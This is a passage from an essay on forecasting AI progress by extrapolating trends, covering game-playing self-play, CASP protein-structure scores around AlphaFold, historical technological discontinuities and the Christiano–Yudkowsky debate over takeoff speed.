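In *Science AMA Series*, Sandholm and Brown (December 2017) made the broader forecast that people would use this line of research in all games with hidden information within 10 to 15 years, or between 2027 and 2032. Later results suggest that hidden information has been less of an obstacle than coordinating with other players.

Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. It has only two players, and one wins what the other loses, so the theory behind two-player poker still applies. MacQueen and Wright include a 2022 Stratego program in their list of notable successes of self-play.

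Self-play has done worse in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Programs that train separately can develop different conventions for what a hint means, and then play badly together. The lemonade sellers have the same problem, although in Hanabi all the players want the same result.

Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for territory in Europe and often need one another's support to advance. MacQueen and Wright cite DORA, a program that used self-play to learn a version of the game without negotiation. It did well against copies of itself but poorly against programs that played like humans. A forecaster who had taken Pluribus as proof that self-play works with any number of players would have been wrong about DORA.

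Facebook AI cautioned in 2019 that Pluribus's approach might not work everywhere, because poker gives players little chance to communicate and collude. By 2022, however, Meta's program Cicero could play Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate. Cicero learned from records of human games as well as from self-play. It negotiated with people in an online league and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

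## Did the accuracy curve for protein structure prediction foretell AlphaFold?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape can take years. Researchers had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence for about fifty years when AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, largely succeeded in 2020. The researchers had tested their predictions in public since 1994, so forecasters could plot accuracy over time and extend the curve.

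### A blind test with new proteins every two years

The scores come from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years, its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, or are about to measure. They release only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing who made each prediction.

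CASP is more trustworthy than most benchmarks because nobody can fit a method to answers that are still secret. But every round uses different proteins, so the average score can change just because the targets are easier or harder. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) – Round XIII* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) reports only very small differences in the difficulty of the hardest targets over the three rounds to 2018. *CASP14*, by the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, describes the 2020 targets as the most difficult yet, so easier targets can't explain AlphaFold 2's result.

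CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) describes the calculation. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one so that they match as closely as possible, then looks at one carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and averages the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) If the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, then

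GDT_TS = (40 + 60 + 80 + 100)/4 = 70.

A random prediction scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75, many atomic details are right too. A score of 100 is very unlikely because the measured structures contain errors. Before 2020, the practical limit seemed to be about 90.

A target's difficulty depends mainly on whether anyone has already measured the structure of a related protein. Proteins with a common ancestor keep much the same fold even after their sequences have diverged so far that the relationship is hard to detect. A group that finds a measured relative can use it as a template and model the differences. CASP calls targets without a detectable template "free modelling" targets. Methods for folding these from physical principles had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not scale to larger ones. Groups could already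 predict the easiest targets well, so the free-modelling scores are the ones to extrapolate.

### Ten flat years and then a rise

Accuracy rose quickly in the first few rounds, though from a very low level. From 1998 to 2002, most of the improvement was on targets of intermediate difficulty, as better search tools found more distant relatives to use as templates. The free-modelling curve then stayed almost flat for about ten years. A forecaster who extended it in 2012 would have predicted hardly any progress for the rest of the decade.

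Progress resumed when researchers learned to find contacts, pairs of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, by comparing related sequences. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group gives the example of a negatively charged amino acid that sits beside a positively charged one in the folded protein but far from it along the chain. If a mutation makes the negative one positive, the two repel each other, and the protein may no longer fold unless the other becomes negative. Over many generations, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program can line up hundreds of related sequences, find positions that change together, and infer that they are in contact.

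For many years, only about 20% of programs' most confident contact predictions were correct. One reason was that if amino acid A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they never touch. New statistical methods considered all the pairs at once and removed many of these false contacts. By 2016 the best group's precision was 47%. In 2018 deep neural networks, which treated the grid of possible contacts like an image, raised it to 70%.

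The structure scores took longer to improve. The statistical methods needed several hundred related sequences, and most of the free-modelling targets in 2014 had too few, so GDT_TS rose only slightly that year and much more in 2016.

Contact precision was closer to the cause of progress than GDT_TS was, but it would still have left the forecast uncertain in 2018. If it had kept rising by 23 points a round, its latest gain, it would have reached 100% in 2021, and the best predictions were already 100% precise on 10 of the 31 free-modelling targets. A forecaster could have concluded either that the whole problem was nearly solved or that the main source of recent progress was about to run out.

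### AlQuraishi's forecast in 2018

DeepMind entered CASP for the first time in 2018, with the first version of AlphaFold, and won. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who had also competed, compared AlphaFold's gain with the average gain per round from 2012 to 2016 in the mean GDT_TS of free-modelling targets. AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times that average. The runner-up, from Yang Zhang's group, gained almost exactly the average amount.

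By AI Impacts' measure, AlphaFold made 3.6 years of progress in two years, a discontinuity of only 1.6 years. Even that figure depends on the average gain from 2012 to 2016, when progress was very uneven. AlQuraishi notes that the rise from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's. If the average gain per round is one unit, the 2014 round added only 0.2 units and the 2016 round about 1.8. AlphaFold's gain was therefore well above the four-year average but about the same as the previous round's. AlQuraishi told readers to take the comparison "with a mountainful of salt".

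The 2016 result made few headlines, but specialists noticed it. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hard targets in 2018, called the last two rounds "2 consecutive huge transformations" in their slides, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*.

AlQuraishi attributed the double gain to AlphaFold combining the benefits of two improvements that academics had made separately. Jinbo Xu's group predicted the distances between amino acids, which are more informative than contacts, but used a simple program to turn them into a structure. Zhang's group still predicted contacts but had a sophisticated folding program. The groups were competing and worked largely in secret, so nobody had put the two together. AlphaFold also predicted distances, and used them so well that it didn't need a sophisticated folding program. AlQuraishi thought that without DeepMind, the combined effect might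 not have appeared until 2020.

He then extended the curve with AlphaFold included. If the faster trend continued, two more rounds would bring the mean GDT_TS to about 85 by 2022, and the problem of predicting the overall fold would be solved.

He gave several reasons to doubt it. He saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new ideas. Laboratories were not publishing new structures at an increasing rate, so developers could not count on getting much more training data. DeepMind's entry into the field was also a one-time event, and its engineering might not produce the same boost again. Brundage had made a similar point about Google's entry into Go.

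### A stricter score put the goal further away

GDT_TS tolerates fairly large errors. A stricter variant, GDT_HA, uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*). AlQuraishi considered GDT_HA more appropriate for most practical uses. Measured by GDT_HA, the 2018 trend was still upward, but much further from a solution than it was by GDT_TS.

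The two scores share three of their four cutoffs, so the difference between them is simple:

GDT_TS − GDT_HA = (percentage within 8 Å − percentage within 0.5 Å)/4

If 20% of the atoms in the earlier example are within 0.5 ångströms, the GDT_HA is (20 + 40 + 60 + 80)/4 = 50, 20 points below the GDT_TS. A prediction with the right fold but imprecise details has a large gap between the two scores, because nearly all its atoms are within 8 ångströms and few are within 0.5.

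The best predictions in 2018 scored roughly 62 on GDT_TS, so reaching 85 in two rounds, by 2022, would take a gain of 11.5 points a round. If GDT_HA rose at the same speed, a 20-point deficit would add 1.7 rounds, or about three and a half years, which moves the date to about 2026. AlQuraishi added that both scores average over the whole protein, so they can hide a local error where a drug has to bind.

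Forecasting from the stricter score would have been sensible but less accurate. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's lead over the other entrants was even larger on scores that rewarded fine detail.

### What the old and faster trends predicted for 2020

The 2020 round had 38 hard targets, of which 23 were free-modelling and 15 were borderline. *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's first-choice predictions for these targets had a mean GDT_TS of 84.6. It gives an average of 62 for the top predictions in 2018. That figure draws on all the groups, so it is probably slightly higher than the first AlphaFold's own average.

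These means and AlQuraishi's forecast are enough to reconstruct both trends approximately. The faster trend is 11.5 points a round, and dividing by 1.8 gives a usual gain of 6.4. The runner-up in 2018 gained 0.8 of a usual gain less than AlphaFold, which puts it about 5 points lower, at 57. (AlQuraishi's chart left out the borderline targets, so the match is not exact.)

| Forecast from the end of 2018 | Points per round | Predicted for 2020 | Reaches 84.6 | AlphaFold 2 early by |
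|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, from the runner-up's 57 | 6.4 | 63 | 2027 | about 7 years |
| Old rate, from the best score of 62 | 6.4 | 68 | 2026 | about 5 years |
| Faster trend, from the best score of 62 | 11.5 | 73.5 | 2022 | about 2 years |

AlphaFold 2 scored 11 points above the faster trend and 21 above the old one. The dates based on the old trend depend on how AlQuraishi's faster trend is defined. The faster trend could also mean the average across all three rounds from 2012 to 2018, whose total gain was 3.8 times the usual one. In that case the usual gain is 9.1 points, and AlphaFold 2 was between four and five years ahead of the runner-up's trend instead of seven. The date based on the faster trend stays the same.

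Whether AlphaFold 2 broke the trend depends more on whether the trend includes the flat decade. At 6.4 points per two-year round, the 22.6-point rise from 62 to 84.6 equals about seven years of progress. It came in one round, so the discontinuity is five years, half of AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump. But a forecaster who began the record in 2002 would have found about 24 points of progress in 16 years, or 1.5 a year. At that rate, the same jump equals 15 years of progress, a discontinuity of 13 years, which exceeds the threshold. (With the larger usual gain, it is between eight and nine years.)

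The old trend was a good forecast for all the groups except DeepMind. The other groups' best first-choice predictions averaged 66.5 on the hard targets, compared with the 63 in the table. That average uses the best prediction for each protein, so no single group did that well, and the real match may be even closer. The other groups had also adopted many of the first AlphaFold's ideas. By 2020 automatic servers were about as accurate as the best entrants of 2018, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) – Round XIV* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

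### How AlQuraishi judged his own forecast

After the 2020 results, some people on Twitter cited AlQuraishi's earlier post as a correct prediction. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi replied that it most certainly was not. When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed it had reached in two years what he had expected in four, with a median GDT_TS of around 80. A few days later he learned that the median was 92.4, and he wrote that he had never thought he would see science move so fast.

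That median covers all the targets, including the easy ones, so it can't be compared with the means in the table, but it does show how far off his other expectation was. In 2018 he had thought that getting the details right, with scores above 90 for most proteins, would take until the late 2020s. He hadn't written this down at the time, so it is weaker evidence than the published forecast, though the recollection doesn't flatter him. AlphaFold 2 got the overall fold right about two years early and the details right seven or more years early. Similarly, the old trend line for Go roughly predicted when a program would first beat a top player but was badly wrong about the timing of what came next.

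AlQuraishi also said that he might have thought such accuracy impossible without simulating the physics of the atoms. The CASP organisers had assumed the same in 2008, when they introduced a separate contest for refining rough predictions. They expected methods that learn from known structures to eventually reach a limit that only physical simulation could overcome. In 2020, no refined prediction came close to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 reached directly.

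### What changed between the two AlphaFolds

The first AlphaFold worked in separate stages. It lined up related sequences and calculated how strongly each pair of positions changed together. A neural network used these summaries to predict a probability for each range of distances between each pair of amino acids. The program turned the probabilities into a smooth energy function that was lower for likelier distances, then adjusted the protein's shape step by step to lower it. DeepMind had first tried more complicated ways of assembling the structure, and discovered only halfway through the 2018 contest that this simple method was enough.

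AlphaFold 2 works from the related sequences themselves rather than from a summary of pairs of positions. Its network uses attention, a technique that gives more weight to the most relevant sequences and positions, and passes information back and forth between the sequences and an internal map of how the amino acids relate to one another. Unlike a summary of pairs, AlphaFold 2 can pick up patterns that involve three or more positions and ignore sequences that don't belong to the family. It also did well on proteins with few known relatives, which had been a serious weakness of earlier methods.

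The other big change was to have the network produce the three-dimensional structure itself, and to train all its parts together to make that structure accurate. The first AlphaFold's network predicted distances, which could contradict one another. If points A and B are 5 ångströms apart, and B and C are 5 apart, then A and C can't be 20 apart, but the network could still predict that, and a later stage had to find a compromise. A network that outputs one structure has to make the distances agree. AlphaFold 2 then passes its answer through the network again to improve it. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group reports that the first attempts often scored 70 to 80 and rose above 90 after a few passes.

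AlQuraishi guessed that using the sequences directly was the most important change, followed by training the whole system together. He based this ranking on a short conference presentation, before DeepMind published a full description, so the order is uncertain.

The accuracy curve showed no sign of these changes because it recorded only the best score in each round. By 2018, AlQuraishi had built a program that trained the whole process together, called RGN, and another group had built one called NEMO. RGN did badly in that year's contest, partly because it used much less information from related sequences, and NEMO did not enter. Even a forecaster who looked at the losing methods would probably have dismissed the idea because of RGN's low score.

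### Single proteins after 2020

AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets in 2020. For about two-thirds of all targets, the best prediction scored above 90, the level at which errors in the measured structures start to matter as much as errors in the predictions. Osnat Herzberg's group, for example, found a mistake in its analysis of a virus protein after comparing its structure with AlphaFold 2's prediction. Henning Tidow's group had been working on a membrane protein for about two years, and solved its structure within hours of getting the prediction.

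The score had little room left to rise. Another gain of 22.6 points would have taken it from 84.6 to 107 in 2022, above the maximum of 100. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) reports that accuracy on single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. On 12 single proteins from the 2024 round, *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* found a mean GDT_TS of 82.5 for AlphaFold 2 and 83.0 to 83.8 for two versions of AlphaFold 3. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reported that the entrants missed no folds.

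Scores were flat in the decade before 2012 because predictions were poor and nobody knew how to improve them. The flat scores after 2022 look the same on a graph, but by then most predictions were about as good as the test could measure.

Protein structure prediction can still distinguish between other kinds of AI system. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on it. The agents did reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them, and they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (2026), Ouyang describes another test, in which general models beat the best automatic methods of the early CASP rounds, but argues that they do so from memory. The structures from those rounds have been public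 for years, so they are no longer a blind test for a model that may have trained on them.

### Complexes, RNA and drug binding

Most proteins work by binding to other molecules, so researchers also need the structures of complexes, in which two or more molecules join. Predictions of complexes improved little between the previous round and 2020. Extending that trend would have given another small gain in 2022, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected a larger one, for two reasons. Better predictions of the separate proteins would help existing programs fit them together, and one group had already used networks developed for single proteins to predict complexes directly. Accuracy did increase greatly in 2022, mainly because of AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it.

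So success on single proteins did predict progress on complexes, at least for people who understood how the methods worked, but it was a poor guide to how far that progress would go. In the 2024 round, over 30% of the complexes were very difficult, and each group got only about a quarter of those right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Each group therefore failed on at least 22% of all the complexes (0.30 × 0.75), counting only failures on the very difficult ones. Most groups used AlphaFold 3 or a version of AlphaFold built for complexes as their main program.

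Many of the failures involved antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise viruses and other foreign material. The two proteins in an ordinary complex have often evolved together for millions of years, so a change in one tends to accompany a change in the other, as happens between parts of a single protein. An antibody and its target have no such shared history, and *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* confirms that AlphaFold 2 is less accurate without these correlated changes. AlphaFold 3 relies on them less, and some groups generate huge numbers of candidate structures in the hope that a few are right, but neither approach had solved the problem by 2024.

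RNA structures have been harder still to predict. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) states that in 2024 deep learning was usually no better than older methods at predicting RNA and DNA structures, and that both kinds of method failed badly when no similar structure was known. Predictions of how small drug-like molecules bind to proteins also often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where there was little similar training data.

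A forecaster in 2020 could have ranked these problems roughly correctly by asking whether each offered the information that AlphaFold 2 had exploited. Ordinary complexes offered it because their parts had evolved together. Antibody complexes did not, and RNA and drug binding often lacked similar examples. This ranking would not have given a date for any of the problems, but the single-protein curve gave no basis for ranking them at all.

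The organisers therefore designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around the remaining weaknesses and added a category for immune complexes. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Xinhua, 2026), which relied on the centre's own account. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures.

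Xinhua gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so its report doesn't show whether predictions of immune complexes have improved since 2024. Even the average scores will be difficult to add to the old curve. When CASP asked laboratories for proteins, it told them that a structure AlphaFold 3 can already predict well is probably too easy: "If it struggles, we want it." Choosing targets this way could lower the average score from one round to the next even as the methods improve.

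## Why do some advances arrive off the trend?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 arrived years ahead of trends that had roughly predicted earlier milestones. A trend continues only while the conditions that produced it stay much the same, and the cases so far suggest that four changes can break it.

An advance can arrive off the trend because money, hardware or staff suddenly increase, as when Google put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo in a field of hobbyists and small university groups. Another cause is a new method that improves faster, such as AlphaFold 2's network, whose parts DeepMind trained together to output an accurate structure. Steady improvement can also reach the point where results become useful. AlphaFold 2's predictions were accurate enough to help laboratories finish structures that had held them up for years. Finally, the problem can change in a way that adds or removes an obstacle.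 Adding a third player to poker removes the guarantee that an equilibrium strategy won't lose, which is why many researchers did not expect a program like Pluribus.

Extra spending tends to raise performance once, after which progress may return to its old rate, but a new method can change the rate itself. Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, work only below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts, the highest such temperature for any known material had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after physicists discovered a new family of superconductors in 1986.

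### Twenty steps at 90% and at 99%

Suppose that a task has 20 steps and that a single mistake ruins it. If the system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^20. Raising p from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 12% to 82%:

| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
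| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Between the first two rows, performance on single steps improves by nine percentage points, while on the 20-step task the system goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable. It becomes dependable on the 100-step task only in the third row, when it has little left to gain on the 20-step task. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a series of jumps on increasingly long tasks.

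A forecaster who knows the number of steps can calculate the reliability at which each jump should come. To have an even chance of finishing, a system needs 96.6% reliability per step for 20 steps (0.5^(1/20)) and 99.3% for 100. The calculation is less exact for real tasks, because some steps are harder than others and a system may notice its own mistakes. A system that gets 90% of steps right on the first attempt and then catches and fixes half its errors has an effective reliability of 95%. It completes 36% of 20-step tasks, rather than the 12% a forecaster would predict from first attempts alone.

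Aeroplanes crossed a threshold of this kind in 1919. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing takes at least 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster while their range was still growing, so the first to make the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts puts the discontinuity in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic at 351 years.

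### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends for that investigation (its main page counts 38). It found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of past progress:

| Event | Measure | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
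| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
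| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | temperature | 140 |

Five more events were clearly between ten and a hundred years ahead of the trend. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier records were too irregular to be sure.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the figure for nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had improved fourfold, from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes 5.6 fourfold gains, or 5,600 years at the old rate, and AI Impacts' fuller data gives about 7,000. Several causes coincided. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, the energy came from a newly discovered physical process, and a chain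 reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

An advance can be a jump on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if we assume exponential growth, but the sizes of earlier warships fit an accelerating curve better, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

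Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, clear discontinuity. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on the chance that a typical technology will have one, because it was looking for jumps. It began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many came from readers, some responding to a bounty, and the researchers found others by searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. They then favoured the cases that looked promising and had data. However, they may have missed some jumps in trends that they followed for only part of their history.

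Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the discontinuities were big. If a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%. In a reply under the post, a member of AI Impacts reported that the group had examined seven of the 12 and that three had passed. Applying that share to all 12 gives about 5 in 50, or 10%. Sempere's sample is less biased than AI Impacts', but the judgements were quicker and relied mostly on encyclopedia articles.

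The chance per year is harder to estimate. For technologies with a big discontinuity, the average wait from first mention was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year. Without printing, and counting from 1750 or the technology's invention, whichever is later, the average wait falls to 88 years and the chance rises to about 1% a year. Sempere multiplied that 1% by 10%, the share of technologies with a large, clear discontinuity, to get 0.1% a year for a technology chosen at random. For AI, Sempere raised the two figures to 2% and 30%, which gives 0.6% a year, but called this adjustment unprincipled.

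Low rates like these can be falsely reassuring in a fast-moving field, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If a new model suddenly completed tasks a thousand times as long as the previous record, it would be about ten doublings, or just under six years, ahead of the trend. Even such a large advance would fall short of the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

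The study included only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. In image recognition, the neural network AlexNet beat earlier programs in 2012, but the contest had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. AI Impacts said in a page last updated in 2020 that it knew of no compelling argument that large discontinuities are more likely in AI than in technology in general, where they are rare, though it considered the question open.

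### Do large jumps come only in neglected fields?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far AlphaGo departed from its trend, and they disagree more broadly about how AI will pass human ability. Christiano expects growth to speed up in stages, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Yudkowsky expects little warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives the sudden version about a one-in-three chance.

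Christiano argues that large jumps come mostly in neglected fields. Before anyone can build a very valuable system, somebody can usually build a slightly worse one that is still useful. If many people are competing, they will build the worse one first and find the easy improvements early. Large jumps should therefore become rarer as investment rises. Go was neglected enough for a large company to leap ahead of individual programmers, but Christiano expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it transforms the economy.

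New methods can fit this account. Christiano thinks a new technology usually starts worse than the old one but improves faster. In an important field, people notice the new technology and invest in it before it takes the lead, so a forecaster can plot the performance of both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

AI Impacts' data gives the argument some support. Sixteen trends that tracked a feature other than the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more. Six trends that tracked something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3. One would expect this if people smooth out progress on the things they care about most. But six trends are very few, and just four measures of structure height and two of warship size produced between 37 and 49 of the total of 88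 discontinuities.

AlphaFold 2 is harder for Christiano to explain. Research groups had competed publicly on protein structure since 1994, and DeepMind's entry in 2018 cannot by itself explain a bigger step by the same company two years later. Christiano said he didn't know how many people worked on the problem and guessed that AlphaFold 2 had little economic value. A forecaster using his rule must decide beforehand which fields are neglected, and that depends on how each field is defined. When the Wright brothers began, few people were building powered aeroplanes, but more were working on balloons and airships.

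Yudkowsky objects that people choose the smooth measures in hindsight. Some part of any invention's history is gradual, so anyone who searches afterwards can find a curve without a break. His favourite example is the first nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next, and the ratio of the new generation's size to the old one's is called the multiplication factor. If the factor is 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value in 10,000 generations, whereas if it is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. A small, smooth rise in the factor can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially.

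He also argues that precursors don't show when a threshold will be reached. The first AlphaFold led to the second, but only the second was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. Researchers in that field at least knew roughly what accuracy they needed, which researchers working on language models often don't. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept that a long-steady line often continues for another year or two, but object that nobody knows which level on the line matters. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, may fall smoothly for years without allowing anyone to predict how well the next model will play chess.

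Astral Codex Ten quotes Yudkowsky comparing the gradualist argument to a "shell game". He objects that when abilities jump, gradualists point to some other trend that stayed smooth, then predict that future abilities will be smooth too. Christiano's best reply is to let Yudkowsky choose the measure. Christiano offered to make gradual forecasts of the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does and its scores on any existing benchmark. If Yudkowsky can't propose a better measure, no result could count against his view.

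Yudkowsky's best answer is that revenue can follow a smooth trend for reasons unrelated to what AI systems can do. For example, regulators may keep a self-driving car off the road for years after it works, and a system that needs no permission could have a far larger effect in the meantime. Christiano's revenue forecasts could therefore all be right until shortly before a break from the trend.

Yudkowsky also cites human evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could easily miss a small change with a huge effect on that ability. AI companies constantly look for such changes, which weakens the comparison, but they might still stumble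 on one.

The two struggled to find something to bet on because both expected fairly steady near-term growth. They eventually bet on whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave this somewhat higher odds. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for gold. A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought that this did not yet meet the bet's terms but was close to a win for Yudkowsky.

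But a success can come early without being sudden. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that a Google model had already solved a medium-hard problem from the United States olympiad by May, and that the problems solved in July were of easy to medium difficulty. The medal came earlier than Christiano expected, but earlier models had come close to that level, as his theory predicts.

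### Forecasting from the difficulty of a task

Past scores are little help in forecasting progress on tasks that AI cannot yet do. Erdil starts from what a task requires, such as computation, training data and a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. He thinks forecasters who start from current systems keep making the same mistake. In a 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to take over tasks whose rules a programmer could write down, but language models now do many tasks that nobody has written rules for.

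Erdil criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu for the same reason. Acemoglu started with the 20% of tasks, by wages, that language models might affect, and assumed that 23% of those would be profitable to automate, or 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting the cost of these tasks by 15% makes them about 17.6% more productive (1/0.85), so the whole economy gains about 0.8% (4.6% of 17.6%). This is close to the 0.7% over ten years that Acemoglu reported. Erdil considers this reasonable for improved language models, but the estimate leaves out every task that AI learns to do later.

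Erdil's alternative uses the human brain as proof of what is possible. By his estimate, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. The largest AI training runs passed that level around 2023, which suggests that developers mainly lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution needed at most 10^45 operations to find one, a limit that Erdil takes from physics.

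He estimates that AI developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations so far, and expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. Suppose that they are equally likely to find the algorithm in each tenfold increase from 10^30 to 10^45. The chance of finding it by 2030 is then

3/15 = 20%,

which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher than the resulting 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

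The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution's search had needed only 10^40 operations, the same calculation would give 3/10, or 30%. The method also relies on a trend, because the thousandfold growth in computation is an extrapolation. The method supports the claim that a score of zero need not stay at zero for long, but gives only a rough idea of when the score will rise.

Erdil's approach may be better at predicting the order in which AI will match people at different tasks than at predicting the dates. Human perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people are probably very efficient at them. Scientific reasoning is much more recent. He therefore expects AI to match people at science before it matches them at physical skills, whereas an influential study of language models had treated scientific work as relatively safe from automation.

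### Forecasts that every curve will soon flatten

Some forecasters instead expect progress to slow. No exponential trend can last forever, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2026 that we can't infer from this when a trend will end. For years, the United Nations forecast that birth rates would soon level off in countries where they kept falling. Energy forecasters also repeatedly and wrongly expected growth in solar installations to stop.

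Alexander asks anyone who predicts an early plateau in AI to explain what would cause it, using estimates of factors such as data-centre construction and algorithmic progress. Without such a model, he would fall back on Lindy's Law and expect the trend to continue for years.

This is a good answer to people who cite the S-curve without further argument. But Alexander picked his main examples because the forecasts of flattening failed, so they are not a fair sample, and neither is AI Impacts' list of jumps. Some trends do flatten abruptly, including one in his own article. Aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour (2,200 miles an hour) because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. AI Impacts finds that the record had been rising by 129 miles an hour each year since 1956. Extending that rate for 50 years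 from the last record in its data, set in 1976, would give about 8,600 miles an hour, four times the actual record.

Forecasters can also go wrong by relying on accepted limits. Physicists thought the leading theory of superconductors ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but a material found in 1987 superconducted at over 90 kelvin.

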